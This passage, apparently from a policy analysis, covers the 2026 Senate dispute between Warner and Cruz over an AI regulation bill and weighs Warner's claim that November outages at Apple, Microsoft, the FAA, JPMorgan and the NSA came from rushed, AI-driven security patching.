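His complaint about haste was fair. The bill was five days old, and Warner was asking the Senate to create a new regulator without a hearing, an amendment or a recorded vote. Warner replied that he had cut the bill down as far as possible and that no senator he had spoken to in either party thought Congress should do nothing.

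The complaint about power is harder to assess because Cruz was negotiating his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Two weeks earlier, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) had described a draft from Senate negotiators that would let the government block unsafe models, place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If Cruz had this draft in mind, he was willing to let the government go further than Warner's July bill would, as long as judges had a say and state AI laws were overridden, and his disagreement with Warner was mostly about who should decide.

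But Cruz had no alternative ready. On the morning he objected, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that his talks with Klobuchar had stopped and that his committee would not act before the election. The same day, technology executives met Trump at the White House and signed a commitment that made each company responsible for the safety of its own technology. Schatz asked on the Senate floor whether companies preparing for record stock market listings would really regulate themselves.

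Support for compulsory tests does not follow party lines exactly. Josh Hawley, Warner's Republican partner on the job-reporting bill, called for them in The Washington Post on the day Cruz objected. Warner should also gain influence in January. Walsh (2026), in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*, describes him as the incoming chairman of the Intelligence Committee. That post goes to the majority party, so Cruz would presumably lose his own chairmanship. Warner would still need Trump's signature and Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

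### The November outages

For a week in November, large computer systems kept failing. Apple's email and photo services went down for hours, and Microsoft's for more than a day. The Federal Aviation Administration halted takeoffs nationwide for nearly five hours. JPMorgan Chase customers could not log in or move money, and then CNN reported that the NSA's classified internal network was down.

Warner said on 17 November that he had seen no indication of a cyberattack, foreign interference or a coordinated effort. His explanation in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) was that AI was finding vulnerabilities so fast that companies and agencies had to patch them "often all at once", greatly straining systems not built for it. Two days later Thompson (2026), in *Warner on recent tech outages*, quoted him as saying there was "no evidence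 this is an AI-generated attack".

Government officials agreed with him, telling a House hearing that they had no indication of coordinated cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further and said there was "zero evidence" that the outages were connected.

The explanation about patching has much less support. The table compares it with the causes that the organizations gave. *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks* (Gatz, 2026) collected most of those causes.

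| Organization | Start or date of report | Cause it gave | Does hurried patching fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 10 November | None disclosed | Unknown |
| Microsoft | 12 November | A months-old server bug that routine network changes exposed | No; Microsoft said the problem was unrelated to AI |
| FAA | 13 November | A flood of data on an old network, possibly from a new router | Poorly; the router was part of a planned upgrade |
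| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug | Possibly, if a recent security fix introduced the bug |
| NSA | 17 November | Scheduled maintenance | Poorly; maintenance may include patches, but this was routine |

None of the five organizations blamed an urgent security fix. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) noted that Warner's statement named no affected system, gave no technical findings and established no common cause. Warner called his assessment preliminary, but he also said that the evidence so far pointed toward "legitimate efforts to secure our systems", and hardly any of the public evidence did. He may again have been relying on secret information, though Microsoft would have little reason to blame an embarrassing old bug if the real cause was a hurried patch.

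The mechanism is plausible. Suppose 500 large organizations each install 50 security fixes a month, and one fix in a thousand causes a serious outage. That makes 25 outages a month. If AI triples the number of fixes, there will be 75, and if engineers under pressure also skip enough testing to double the failure rate, there will be 150. No attacker is involved, and each outage has its own technical cause, as Rubio said of the ones in November. Detecting this would require counting outages over many months and checking how many followed a security fix, because a few famous failures in one week can't show it.

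Organizations also can't avoid the risk by patching slowly. On 13 November, the day the FAA stopped flights, the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers had been using an AI-powered testing tool to automate attacks since August. Some had gained privileged access to a system in under three hours, according to Gatz. Unlike the NSA's exercise, these were real break-ins, and they are better evidence for the general danger Warner described in April than his statements about classified networks.

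Warner used the outages to renew his push for the September bill. Under the bill, AI developers would report incidents involving their own models, but a bank would not have to disclose that a rushed patch had taken down its systems. If Warner is right about the cause, a more useful rule would require banks, airlines and government agencies to report whether a major outage followed an emergency security fix, and how long they had tested the fix before installing it.
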